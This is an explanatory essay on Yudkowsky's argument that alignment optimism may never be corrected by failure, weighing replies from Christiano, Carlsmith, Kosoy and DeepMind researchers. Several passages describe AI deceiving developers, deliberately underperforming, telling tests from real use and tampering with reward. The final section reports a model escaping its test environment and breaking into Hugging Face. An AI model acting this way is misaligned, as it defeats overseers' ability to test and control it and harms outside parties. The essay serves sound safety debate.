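# Yudkowsky's argument that optimism about AI alignment may never be corrected by failure

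## What Yudkowsky's item 37 says

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American researcher and writer who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he helped found. In 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls its title self-explanatory.

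Yudkowsky's subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, or more. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses "general" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics or category theory, even though evolution never selected anyone for skill at either. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when it could do otherwise. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that performs some enormous engineering task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts the problem as solved if anyone at all survives.

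On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He had tried several times to write a well-organized case and failed, so he settled for what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants." The list has 43 numbered items in three sections.

Section A (items 1 to 9) is about strategy. Yudkowsky argues that AI will not stop at the human level, that a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone, and that the world cannot simply decide not to build one, because the hardware is everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Section B (items 10 to 36) is technical. In most of it, he argues that good behavior developers train into a weak, safe system may not carry over to a strong, dangerous one, and that they could not tell whether it had by looking inside. Section C (items 37 to 43) is about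 the people working on these problems. It opens with an imagined reader who grants that the problems are significant but objects that a whole field now calls itself "AI Safety" and must surely be making lots of progress.

Item 37 is the start of Yudkowsky's answer. He is harsher in the rest of the section, where he writes that the field is not remotely productive on the problems that matter and that nobody has a plan that survives a few minutes of criticism. Nearly four years after the list appeared, commenters on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* were still disputing how well some of its technical items had held up, including item 8, on whether an AI that becomes good at the tasks people want will also become good at the ones they don't.

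### The text of the item

Yudkowsky begins with a "bright-eyed" young scientist, engineer or entrepreneur who takes on a problem that turns out to be very difficult. Often the field's "cynical old veterans" try to warn the newcomer. The newcomer doesn't listen, because he or she finds warnings tedious and wants to get on with solving the problem.

Then the brilliant theory turns out to be wrong, or the machine keeps breaking, or society wants the innovation less than its inventor had hoped. After enough of these failures, the newcomer becomes a veteran who can warn the next newcomer. Yudkowsky is fairly relaxed about this cycle. He says it may not be optimal, but it is a life cycle one can nod along to, as if watching a nature show.

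In Yudkowsky's story, people ignore the veterans and change their minds only when they fail. He then turns to new fields, which have no veterans yet. People in such a field can be very optimistic with nobody to contradict them, and his example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project on AI. But the lack of veterans matters less than it first seems, because failure can still correct the newcomers, who will then become the field's first veterans.

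Yudkowsky observes that a planet relying on failure to correct its optimists is in a poor position to survive if the first big failure kills everyone before they can learn from it. The field then never gets any veterans. He does not suppose that alignment researchers are more naive than the young scientists and entrepreneurs he started with. They may be just as naive, but without the chance to learn from failure.

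He concludes that once you start to suspect you are in such a situation, you should "do the Bayesian thing," a reference to the theory of how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. He takes this to mean adopting now the view you can predict you would hold later. You can foresee that unexpected difficulties will make you a cynic, or would if you lived, so you should become one right away. He does not ask for proof that the first failure would be fatal, which is sensible on his own terms, since that proof might come only from everyone dying.

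Yudkowsky ends the item by complaining that everybody else treats the absence of failure so far as permission to stay optimistic. No veterans tell them otherwise, and nothing has proved that the work won't be easy. He thinks they are confident because they know nothing about the difficulties ahead. If he is right about the kind of problem this is, the lack of veterans and the lack of a catastrophe are poor evidence for optimism, because both would be missing at this stage even if the optimists were badly wrong. He returns to the point in item 43, where he imagines a more competent civilization. People there answer a warning about a future lethal problem with a plan, or with a reason why it won't arise, instead of saying that everyone will have to wait for experimental evidence.

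Item 37 appears only in the 2022 text of the list. The edited version that MIRI hosts, last updated on 21 May 2025, keeps items 1 to 36 with modest changes but abridges Section C. The section now begins with Yudkowsky's complaint that people who say they are aiming for AGI put less diligence into finding technical flaws in their plans than civil engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. It then gives shortened passages from items 38 and 43, including the remark about waiting for experimental evidence.

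### The argument in four steps

Without the slippers and the nature show, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who are new to a hard problem expect too much.
2. Failure normally corrects them.
3. In alignment, the first major failure may be fatal to everyone, so the correction may never come.
4. People working on alignment should therefore correct themselves beforehand, and take on the pessimism that failure would have taught them.

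The first three steps are empirical. One could check whether newcomers to hard problems start out too hopeful, and whether failure then sobers them, by studying how various fields began. Yudkowsky claims only that this has happened "quite often," which allows for exceptions. The claim that alignment's first major failure may be fatal is also empirical, but it is a forecast about machines that did not exist when he made it, so the history of other fields cannot settle it. Yudkowsky offers no evidence for it in item 37 and relies instead on the 36 items before it.

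Step 4 is a rule of reasoning that someone who can already foresee which way the evidence will change their view should change it now. No observation about AI would refute that rule. A critic would have to show that it is a bad rule, that it does not apply here, or that it supports a much milder conclusion than Yudkowsky's. He gives no figure for how far a researcher's hopes should fall.

The reconstruction also shows that the argument assumes alignment is hard, or at least probably hard, which is easy to miss in the original. Yudkowsky describes newcomers who take on a problem "that turns out to be really quite difficult," so the pattern leaves out everyone who was optimistic about a problem that turned out to be manageable. Yudkowsky thinks alignment is one of the hard problems, and most of the list is his attempt to show it, but item 37 gives no further reason to think so.

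Item 37 is about what researchers expect and makes no technical claim about AI. In item 27, by contrast, Yudkowsky argues that if you train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, you get partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Researchers can test that in a laboratory. Item 37 is about how much comfort the people running such a test should take from a result that looks good. Someone could therefore reject much of Section B and still accept that alignment researchers are probably too hopeful. Accepting all of item 37 would give someone a reason to trust their own optimism less, but would not tell them how an AI would go wrong.

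In item 41, Yudkowsky says that some of his own analysis is sure to be mistaken, but that correcting the mistakes need not make the outlook more hopeful. This is similar to item 37, in which the newcomer's surprises are all unpleasant.

### The first critical try

The step about a fatal first failure rests on what Yudkowsky, in item 3 of the list, calls the "first critical try." This is the first time anyone operates an AI capable of killing or permanently disempowering humanity, when nobody could undo a failure of alignment. One of his examples is a system smart enough to design molecular machinery, whose makers have authorized it to build some. Another is a system that can break out onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. A third is a system that can manipulate people like machines and has any two-way channel of communication with them.

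Yudkowsky grants in the same item that researchers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems that won't kill anyone. But he argues that once systems are strong enough, nobody can learn from an error because it would leave nobody alive. He thinks practically all of the real danger comes from this. If humanity could rewind four years every time an AGI destroyed everything, he thinks, people would work out which ideas were any good within a century. In his preliminary remarks, he adds that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. So he thinks ordinary human science could solve alignment, but that researchers lack the retries and time they would need. He thinks time is short because he expects groups with fewer and fewer resources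 to become able to build AGI.

The phrase has caused a lot of confusion. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to clear some of it up in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He points out that sipping from a bottle of water is, in a sense, a critical try, because you are assuming the water isn't poisoned and wouldn't get to learn from being wrong. Nobody worries about it, because being wrong is so unlikely. A critical try is alarming only if there is a decent chance of failure, and the phrase doesn't imply that there is.

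Carlsmith ties the term "first critical try" to a decisive strategic advantage, the ability of an AI to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People are safe before that point as long as the AI cannot take over, and afterwards their safety depends on it choosing not to. He adds complications that matter for item 37. The advantage might belong to a group of AIs that can coordinate, none of which is strong enough alone. It may arrive gradually, through a succession of systems with better and better odds of taking over. People might not know that the first critical try was under way, and getting through it would not end the danger, since someone could later build a stronger system. He also doubts that a single AI must ever reach this position, and thinks people should work to ensure that none does.

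Yudkowsky returned to the phrase in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He explains that having only one try is a property of a whole project, and that the project can still include any number of small mistakes along the way. Someone who starts a shoe company gets many attempts at designing a good shoe, but usually only one attempt at the company. He had found that people in AI safety kept taking "one try" to mean that nothing can be learned from earlier systems, or that a superintelligence would win instantly, so he suggested calling it the "Irretrievability Problem" instead.

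The argument in item 37 depends on the claim that humanity would not survive a failure on the first critical try at alignment. If every failure were survivable, the optimists would fail, learn and try again like everyone else, and there would be little reason to press them to become cynical sooner.

Yet Yudkowsky's claim about the first critical try does not fully support item 37. In item 3 he says that a failure would be fatal if it happened when the AI was strong enough to kill everyone. In item 37 he writes of the first *major* failure, which could be a different event. Weaker systems might fail first, badly enough to frighten their makers without killing them, and the field would then have veterans before the critical try. His argument therefore requires that those earlier failures be too few, or too unlike the later ones, to correct the field's optimism.

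Yudkowsky argues for something like this in Section B. In item 13, he writes that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear naturally in systems weak enough to be safe. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If, knowing nothing else, we assume that this problem appears about as early as the average one, then around half of the problems will appear only after it, when developers can no longer take good behavior at face value. In item 15, he adds that a fast gain in capability could make many problems appear at about the same time. Carlsmith rightly treats this as a separate claim from the one about the first critical try, since one can accept that some failure would be final and still think that researchers can learn enough before it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who published a long reply two weeks after the list came out, puts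 much more weight than Yudkowsky does on what researchers can learn from experiments beforehand.

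## Do new fields begin too optimistic, and does failure correct them?

### The Dartmouth summer

Yudkowsky's one historical example in item 37 comes from AI. In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues sent the Rockefeller Foundation *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College trying to make machines use language, form abstractions, improve themselves and solve problems that only humans could then solve. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a single summer.

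That promise is more modest than its reputation suggests, and on a generous reading the group kept it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arrived partway through the summer with the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself* describes it as the conference's only substantial running demonstration. But Newell and Simon brought the program with them, and the larger hope that these problems would soon be solved was badly wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) judged that nobody had completed any of the tasks on the list 58 years after the conference.

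Machines can now do much of what the Dartmouth group predicted in 1955. People talk to them in ordinary language and give them work that only humans could do then. But this took decades longer than the group expected.

They also misjudged the main difficulty. They wrote that the major obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, rather than a lack of machine capacity. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the four, had designed the IBM 701, which had about nine kilobytes of memory. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the growth in computing power since then as a critical driver of what AI can do.

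The four proposers don't fit Yudkowsky's story very well, because they weren't all bright-eyed youngsters. Claude Shannon had founded information theory, and Rochester had spent seven years on radar and seven on computers. Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful, and think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. They suggest that the four had a long record of reducing complicated problems to simple models and assumed that intelligence could be simplified in the same way. If so, experience made them overconfident, and a good record in machine learning would not protect alignment researchers from the same mistake.

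### What experience does to forecasts

Yudkowsky chose the Dartmouth example knowing how it turned out, so it can't show how often newcomers expect too much. Psychologists have better data on a smaller version of the problem. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the "planning fallacy," in which people believe their own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late.

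In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were finishing their honors theses. They asked each student for a best estimate of the submission date, and for the dates they would expect if everything went as well as possible and if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual submission dates.

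On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days and took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by their best estimate, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. These averages leave out four students who had not submitted two semesters later, so the real gap was larger. The estimates did contain some information, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

A thesis is a familiar task that students know to be possible, and results from 37 undergraduates may not apply to a scientific field. But the tendency to be too optimistic is widespread, and *Backward planning* cites evidence of it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. If people are too optimistic about work they have done before, they are unlikely to be realistic about a problem nobody has solved. This is decent support for the first step of Yudkowsky's argument.

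The evidence supports the second step, that failure normally corrects people, less well. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished about two thirds of their earlier projects later than expected. Yet students made little use of such experience when predicting how long new work would take. When the researchers had another group think aloud while making predictions, 71% of the students' thoughts were plans for how the work would go and only 7% concerned past experience. Students also blamed temporary, one-off causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's.

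In another experiment, the researchers gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and asked when they would finish it. One group simply made a prediction. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, but was still significantly too optimistic. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went like the earlier ones, and to describe how that could happen. This group was no longer too optimistic on average, predicting 7.0 days and taking 7.0. But its individual predictions were no more accurate than those of the other groups. All three groups were off by about two days on average, and the third group's errors cancelled out because some students finished earlier than predicted and others later.

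So failure doesn't make people realistic unless they connect it to the job in front of them, and even then they may become gloomier without knowing any more. In the last study in the series, people who predicted when somebody else would finish erred the other way, expecting the work to take longer than it did. Yudkowsky's cynical veteran is in much the same position when listening to a newcomer's plans.

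AI forecasters have not learned much from failure either. Two researchers at MIRI searched for published predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, and found 95 that gave a timeline. Armstrong and colleagues found that over a third of these put the arrival of human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts did no differently from anyone else, and predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as the rest. After decades of missed dates, forecasters seem to have moved the date later and kept the same interval. Armstrong and colleagues stress that experts judge poorly when they get little feedback, or get it late, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out whether they were right. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it shows optimism persisting when feedback is slow.

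Still, experts are sometimes too cautious. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that survey estimates moved later after 2016, until most of the combined estimates for human-level AI fell between 2040 and 2070. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a 2023 survey then gave a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey. AI had presumably advanced faster than the experts expected, which corrected their caution. Armstrong and colleagues also had volunteers assess the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, a famously optimistic futurist, and found the predictions surprisingly good, although Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

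All of these forecasts are about when someone will build AI, not how hard it will be to align. A person who expects AGI in five years may be optimistic about the engineering and terrified of the result. The forecasts show that people in this field predict timelines badly, but not that alignment researchers in particular are too optimistic.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts a version of the second step. "Humanity usually solves technical problems by iterating and fixing failures," he writes, adding that people often settle disagreements about method very slowly, by seeing what works. People can fix failures this way and still commit the planning fallacy. Survival depends on the designs, which can improve without the engineer becoming a cynic. An engineer can misjudge schedules for forty years while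 the bridges get steadily better, because a collapse exposes the flaw in a design whether or not it changes anyone's temperament.

Christiano responds directly to item 37 in his twelfth disagreement. He says Yudkowsky makes many concrete claims about how research works, such as the talk of "bright-eyed optimism", but he doesn't think they are based on the history of science, familiarity with how modern academic disciplines work, or research experience. He cites two of Yudkowsky's predictions as evidence.

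One was about the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in the 1960s to help explain mass. In November 2009 Yudkowsky predicted that it would not be found. According to *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, he didn't think modern physics was sound enough to predict such a thing. He bet $25 that the 2014 *Review of Particle Physics* would contain no evidence for the particle strong enough to count as a discovery, and LessWrong's *Bets registry* records that he lost. The other prediction was that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. The leading systems have since come from companies that spend billions of dollars on them.

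The Higgs bet is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky, since he distrusted the confidence of a mature field and the field was right. But the bet concerned veterans, and item 37 is about newcomers. The prediction about a small group arguably helps Yudkowsky's case, because anyone who expected a few people to build AGI was underestimating the work involved, much as the Dartmouth group did. Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he gives no historical examples of newcomers who were realistic. He has weakened Yudkowsky's authority on the subject more than the claim about newcomers.

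Christiano's eleventh disagreement is a stronger objection. By 2022 Yudkowsky had worked on alignment for two decades, and could reasonably see himself as the cynical veteran whom nobody listens to. Christiano replies that society has put very little effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He therefore treats MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as weak evidence that none exists, since the failure may have more to do with the few people who tried than with the problem.

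In April 2026, the LessWrong user lc reviewed Yudkowsky's list and concluded that four years of AI progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano had expected developers to train AI systems on small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those abilities in large projects, at first alongside many humans. lc thought this described the systems of 2026 well, and complained that Yudkowsky was regularly the only party not making testable predictions.

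Some commenters thought this was too generous to Christiano. One pointed out that Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had become less confident that AI would transform the economy gradually. The same commenter still put Christiano slightly ahead. Another replied that he would have made bad predictions if he had deferred to what he understood MIRI to be saying.

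Yudkowsky's usual defense, as lc reports it, is that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. lc answers that some of his critics did predict the path, and may understand the physics better than he does. That is a reason to listen to Christiano about how AI research goes, but it is weak evidence about whether alignment researchers are too hopeful. lc didn't grade item 37 or anything else in Section C, saying that an outsider to the field had no experience to dispute it with.

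### Caution before and after disasters

In August 2022, members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight people rated Yudkowsky's arguments on a scale from agree to disagree and added anonymous comments. Some read his original text, and others read summaries of a sentence or two. The team later thought it should have asked for separate ratings of each statement and of what it implied about the risk, because people often agreed with the statement but not the implication.

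The team labeled item 37 "Optimism until failure" and did not include it in its lists of the arguments that drew the most agreement, disagreement or controversy. The respondent who left the only comment on it mostly disagrees, saying that humanity seems generally risk-averse and citing helicopter parenting and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medicines in the United States.

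The FDA is an odd choice, because much of its caution came from disasters. In 1937 an American company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law required companies to test drugs for safety until Congress passed one the next year. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by using the powers Congress created after the first disaster. Congress still tightened the law in 1962, requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. This is close to the life cycle Yudkowsky describes, with the regulator in the veteran's role.

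Molecular biologists offer a better counterexample. In 1974, although nobody had been hurt, a group of them asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged more dangerous. The United States government later relaxed its rules as the feared harms did not appear, so experience corrected the field's caution.

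Asilomar shows that scientists in a new field can restrain themselves before a disaster, which is what Yudkowsky wants. But one exception doesn't refute his claim that the pattern has played out "quite often", and biologists already had long experience of handling dangerous microbes. They were also cautious about harm while remaining hopeful about the science. The DeepMind respondent conflates these two attitudes. A summary contributed to this by turning Yudkowsky's story about newcomers to hard problems into a claim about people's default response to uncertainty.

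### The comparison with alchemy

By 2025 Yudkowsky was making a related argument that relied less on psychology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares compare alignment to alchemy. An online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, explains the comparison. If alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, none would have worked. The rabies treatments devised by doctors who believed in the four humors would all have failed too. Modern physicists can turn tiny amounts of lead into gold, and modern doctors can prevent rabies if they treat a patient soon after the bite, because their fields have matured.

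The comparison attributes the optimists' mistake to the lack of a theory for judging which plans could work, so they needn't be young or naive to make it. It also explains why having many plans is less reassuring than it sounds, since plans that share the same missing knowledge will tend to fail together. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might not learn very much from one failure even if they could survive it. They argue that if humanity destroyed itself with a superintelligence and then went back a week, experts still wouldn't know what the AI had been thinking.

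The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, in a paper called "Alchemy and AI." He described a pattern of early success followed by lofty claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. Armstrong and colleagues think he was remarkably prescient for an outsider and might have done the field some good if he had been less antagonistic. AI researchers therefore had a cynic to warn them nine years after Dartmouth, but they paid him little attention.

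But the AI researchers whom Dreyfus compared to alchemists eventually had a good deal of success. He had claimed that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language, and they now do so every day. Researchers achieved this without the mature theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares say is still missing. The comparison with alchemy assumes that alignment is like turning lead into gold, which was impossible with medieval chemistry, rather than like the many things people learned to do before they could explain them. The rabies example also fits the argument poorly. In 1885, decades before anyone saw the virus, Louis Pasteur used a vaccine to treat a boy bitten by a rabid dog, though he had been able to test it on dogs first.

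## Can survivable failures teach enough before a fatal one?

Pasteur could learn from dogs because rabies affects a dog much as it affects a boy, and because a dog's death would not have ended the research. Alignment researchers can also practice on AI systems too weak to kill everyone. Step 3 of Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much researchers can learn from those systems before the first critical try, when a failure would be final.

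### What Christiano grants and what he denies

Christiano accepts much of this step, though he is a critic. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality won't "force us" to solve it until it is too late. A manufacturer whose planes keep crashing soon loses its customers, but a company can sell an AI that behaves well enough today without knowing how a much stronger version would behave. Christiano concludes that people will have to settle some of the biggest questions by careful reasoning, because they won't learn the answers from experience in time. He also thinks no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision.

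Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about what researchers can find out if they choose to look. He accuses Yudkowsky of often conflating two claims, that alignment has to work on the first critical try and that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts the first and rejects the second. Researchers have toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they can't yet answer, and standards for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI) that their tools don't yet meet. All of these can show researchers, without anybody dying, that their work has fallen short.

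The feedback exists, but nothing forces a company to wait for it or act on it. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific problem much less. If he is right, experiments could correct the researchers' optimism while their employers carried on anyway.

Christiano also answers item 13, where Yudkowsky warns that a deceptive AI would hide other problems from its developers. He thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies and the hidden problems never matter. If they succeed, they can study the rest. This assumes that researchers could tell when they had solved deception, but an AI that had merely become better at deceiving them might produce the same encouraging results.

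The DeepMind team members who rated Yudkowsky's list in 2022 mostly held a view similar to Christiano's. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, four respondents commented on item 3, about the first critical try, and all mostly agreed with it. Two called it misleading and pointed to Christiano's objection. Another said that if "dangerous" just means that failure leads to extinction, the claim is a truism.

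The team also largely agreed with item 14, the claim that some problems may first appear only in fully dangerous settings. But one respondent called the item "misleadingly true," because researchers can create similar problems earlier on purpose. Item 13 divided the team more. One respondent expected many problems to appear early and many others not to. Another thought researchers could look for examples in weaker systems, such as an AI that tampers with its own reward. The team listed a question that might explain some of these disagreements, which is whether AI systems will become useful for alignment research before or after they become capable of advanced deception.

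Researchers have since produced many alarming examples, but it's still unclear what they mean. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention laboratory experiments in which AI systems tried to kill their operators. They admit that nobody can tell how much of this behavior was strategic and how much was the AI playing the role it thought an AI should play. Engineers can therefore easily dismiss any particular warning, and they may usually be right to do so.

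### Rehearsals

People do sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* is the moon landing. He says people manage this by working in safer settings that are similar enough to the real one. NASA sent astronauts around the Moon in December 1968, flew a lander to within about nine miles of the surface in May 1969, and landed astronauts two months later. Carlsmith hopes for something similar with AI, where developers might catch systems attempting to take over and learn from the attempts.

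He also sees how the comparison could fail. Unlike the Moon, an AI might actively work against people's efforts to learn about its motives, for example by behaving better during a rehearsal.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, raised a similar worry in a review of Christiano's post. Christiano had argued that an AI could not easily hide its abilities, because training favors systems that do impressive things. Kosoy replied that developers may train an AI on tasks with plenty of data and then use it on tasks with little, where it could fail on purpose. Alignment research may well be one of the tasks with little data, since success there is harder to define than success at making AI more capable.

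Kosoy agrees with Christiano that experiments are valuable and that Yudkowsky is too confident. But she thinks researchers lack the theory to extrapolate from their experiments to stronger systems. She expects them to learn something but worries that they won't learn enough in time unless they stop building more capable AI.

Yudkowsky objected to Kosoy's review describing him as someone who hopes to solve alignment on paper. He replied that he doesn't expect theory to work either, even with some safe practice on weaker systems. He wants humanity to back off and find ways to make people more intelligent before trying again.

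### Two space probes and a line of forts

In May 2026 Yudkowsky set out his case at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, using three historical examples.

Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers couldn't repair it in person, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its aging battery, and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the mistake. Yudkowsky argues that a repair mechanism doesn't help when it is the part that fails. For AI, the equivalent would be a failure in the monitoring, or a system that resists people's attempts to change it.

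Viking 1 is an odd example to use in a pessimistic argument, though, because it was the first American attempt to land on Mars and it succeeded. The lander operated on the surface for more than six years, while NASA had planned for 90 days.

Mars Observer supports Yudkowsky's argument better. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that vapors from the fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded. NASA had learned from earlier probes, tested equipment on Earth and understood the relevant physics. Yudkowsky grants that all this helped, and that the mission would have failed much sooner without it. But NASA's ground tests couldn't reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity, and what it had learned didn't save the mission.

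In his third example, experience had given French commanders confidence in beliefs that were no longer true. From 1929, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that Yudkowsky thinks would easily have won the First World War. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and more likely a week, to get through the Ardennes forests, leaving time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes and France fell.

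One commenter disputed this history, saying that the forts pushed the fighting into Belgium, as France intended, and that France then lost the battle there. The French plan still failed, but on this account the forts are a less clear example of learning from the wrong war. Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and succeeded.

Yudkowsky's best argument in the essay is that you can't find out whether someone would be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, because they can work out when stealing is worth it. Researchers have to experiment on AI that is too weak to take over, and an AI that reasons well will know that it is too weak. A commenter compared this to spacecraft software with a hidden setting that is on during every test and off only when astronauts are aboard. Engineers can usually make a test of a valve more informative by making it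 more realistic, because a valve can't detect that it is being tested. With a capable AI, they would also have to make sure that it couldn't tell the test from real use.

### "Nothing" or "not enough"

More than a hundred comments followed, many of them about whether Christiano and others had misrepresented Yudkowsky. His defenders said he had never claimed that researchers would learn nothing, only that they wouldn't learn enough. One compared the critics to someone who hears a painter worry about being able to pay the rent and replies that selling paintings brings in money.

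The defenders are right about the wording, since item 3 of the original list allows for gathering information from weaker systems. But a commenter who reread the list found it extremely negative about how much that information would help with dangerous systems, and judged Christiano's summary a mild exaggeration, scoring it "25% strawman."

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher whose old comments had also come up, restated his view that there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that people can substantially reduce that chance by preparing with weaker systems. They can study those systems, use them to do alignment research, and make the rest of the world harder to attack. Marks said the essay hadn't changed his mind. It made clear that people can in principle prepare for critical tries, but it didn't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky about how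 much preparing with weaker systems helps.

He has a point. Yudkowsky's analogies show that people can know a great deal and still fail, but not how much of what researchers learn from one AI will hold for the next, and analogies that suggest a different answer are easy to find. A former aerospace engineer in the comments discussed cubesats, small satellites that universities and startups often build. Through about 2009, roughly half of them failed at launch or within days. The figure later fell to around 20%. The engineer attributed the drop mainly to companies launching many copies and to builders buying parts that had already flown, but these builders could survive their early failures and try again.

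An invented example shows why the amount matters so much. Suppose an AI system has 100 independent flaws, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone if developers leave it in place. The chance of survival is then 0.9 raised to the power of the number of flaws that remain.

| Flaws fixed beforehand | Flaws left | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 0.003% |
| 50 | 50 | about 0.5% |
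| 90 | 10 | about 35% |
| 99 | 1 | 90% |

Researchers who had fixed half the flaws could truthfully say that experiments had taught them a lot. They would have made survival nearly 200 times more likely, but everyone would still almost certainly die. So Christiano's claim that people can learn a great deal and Yudkowsky's claim that they won't learn enough could both be true.

If the flaws are independent, learning whether one is fatal doesn't change the odds for the others. But real flaws probably share causes. In the extreme case, where the remaining flaws are either all fatal or all survivable, the chance of survival would be 90% whether there were 50 left or one, which would favor the optimists.

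But the table also assumes that the flaws researchers miss are no worse than the ones they find. Yudkowsky expects them to be worse, because safe tests will tend to miss problems that appear only in dangerous systems. If ten flaws remained and each had a 30% chance of being fatal, the chance of survival would fall from 35% to about 3%.

There may also be more than one critical try. A commenter who had taken part in war games at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected several, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. If two tries each had a one-in-three chance of failure, and the chances were independent, the overall chance of disaster would be 56%. The commenter suggested that developers could improve the odds by running massive, realistic tests beforehand, so that less about the critical try would be new, or by adding layers of monitoring and backup, so that a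 failure would be less likely to be final.

### Getting a warning and acting on it

People also have to act on what they learn from failures. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fiber hull. When critics said the hull would fail, OceanGate replied that it had sensors to monitor the strain.

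In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, warned that repeated dives could damage the hull, which might then fail in milliseconds, too fast for monitoring to help. The company fired him. Two months later, outside experts sent it a letter of concern. On 15 July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate took the submersible on several more deep dives without incident. On 18 June 2023 the submersible imploded, killing all five people aboard.

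Yudkowsky and Soares blame the lack of a mature theory that OceanGate could have used to tell which readings were dangerous. That is only a partial explanation, because Lochridge and the outside experts understood the danger well enough to warn the company five years earlier. OceanGate didn't act on the warnings, which fits Christiano's institutional problem at least as well as Yudkowsky's scientific one.

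AI companies got a much larger warning in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards turned off. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the AI was its own.

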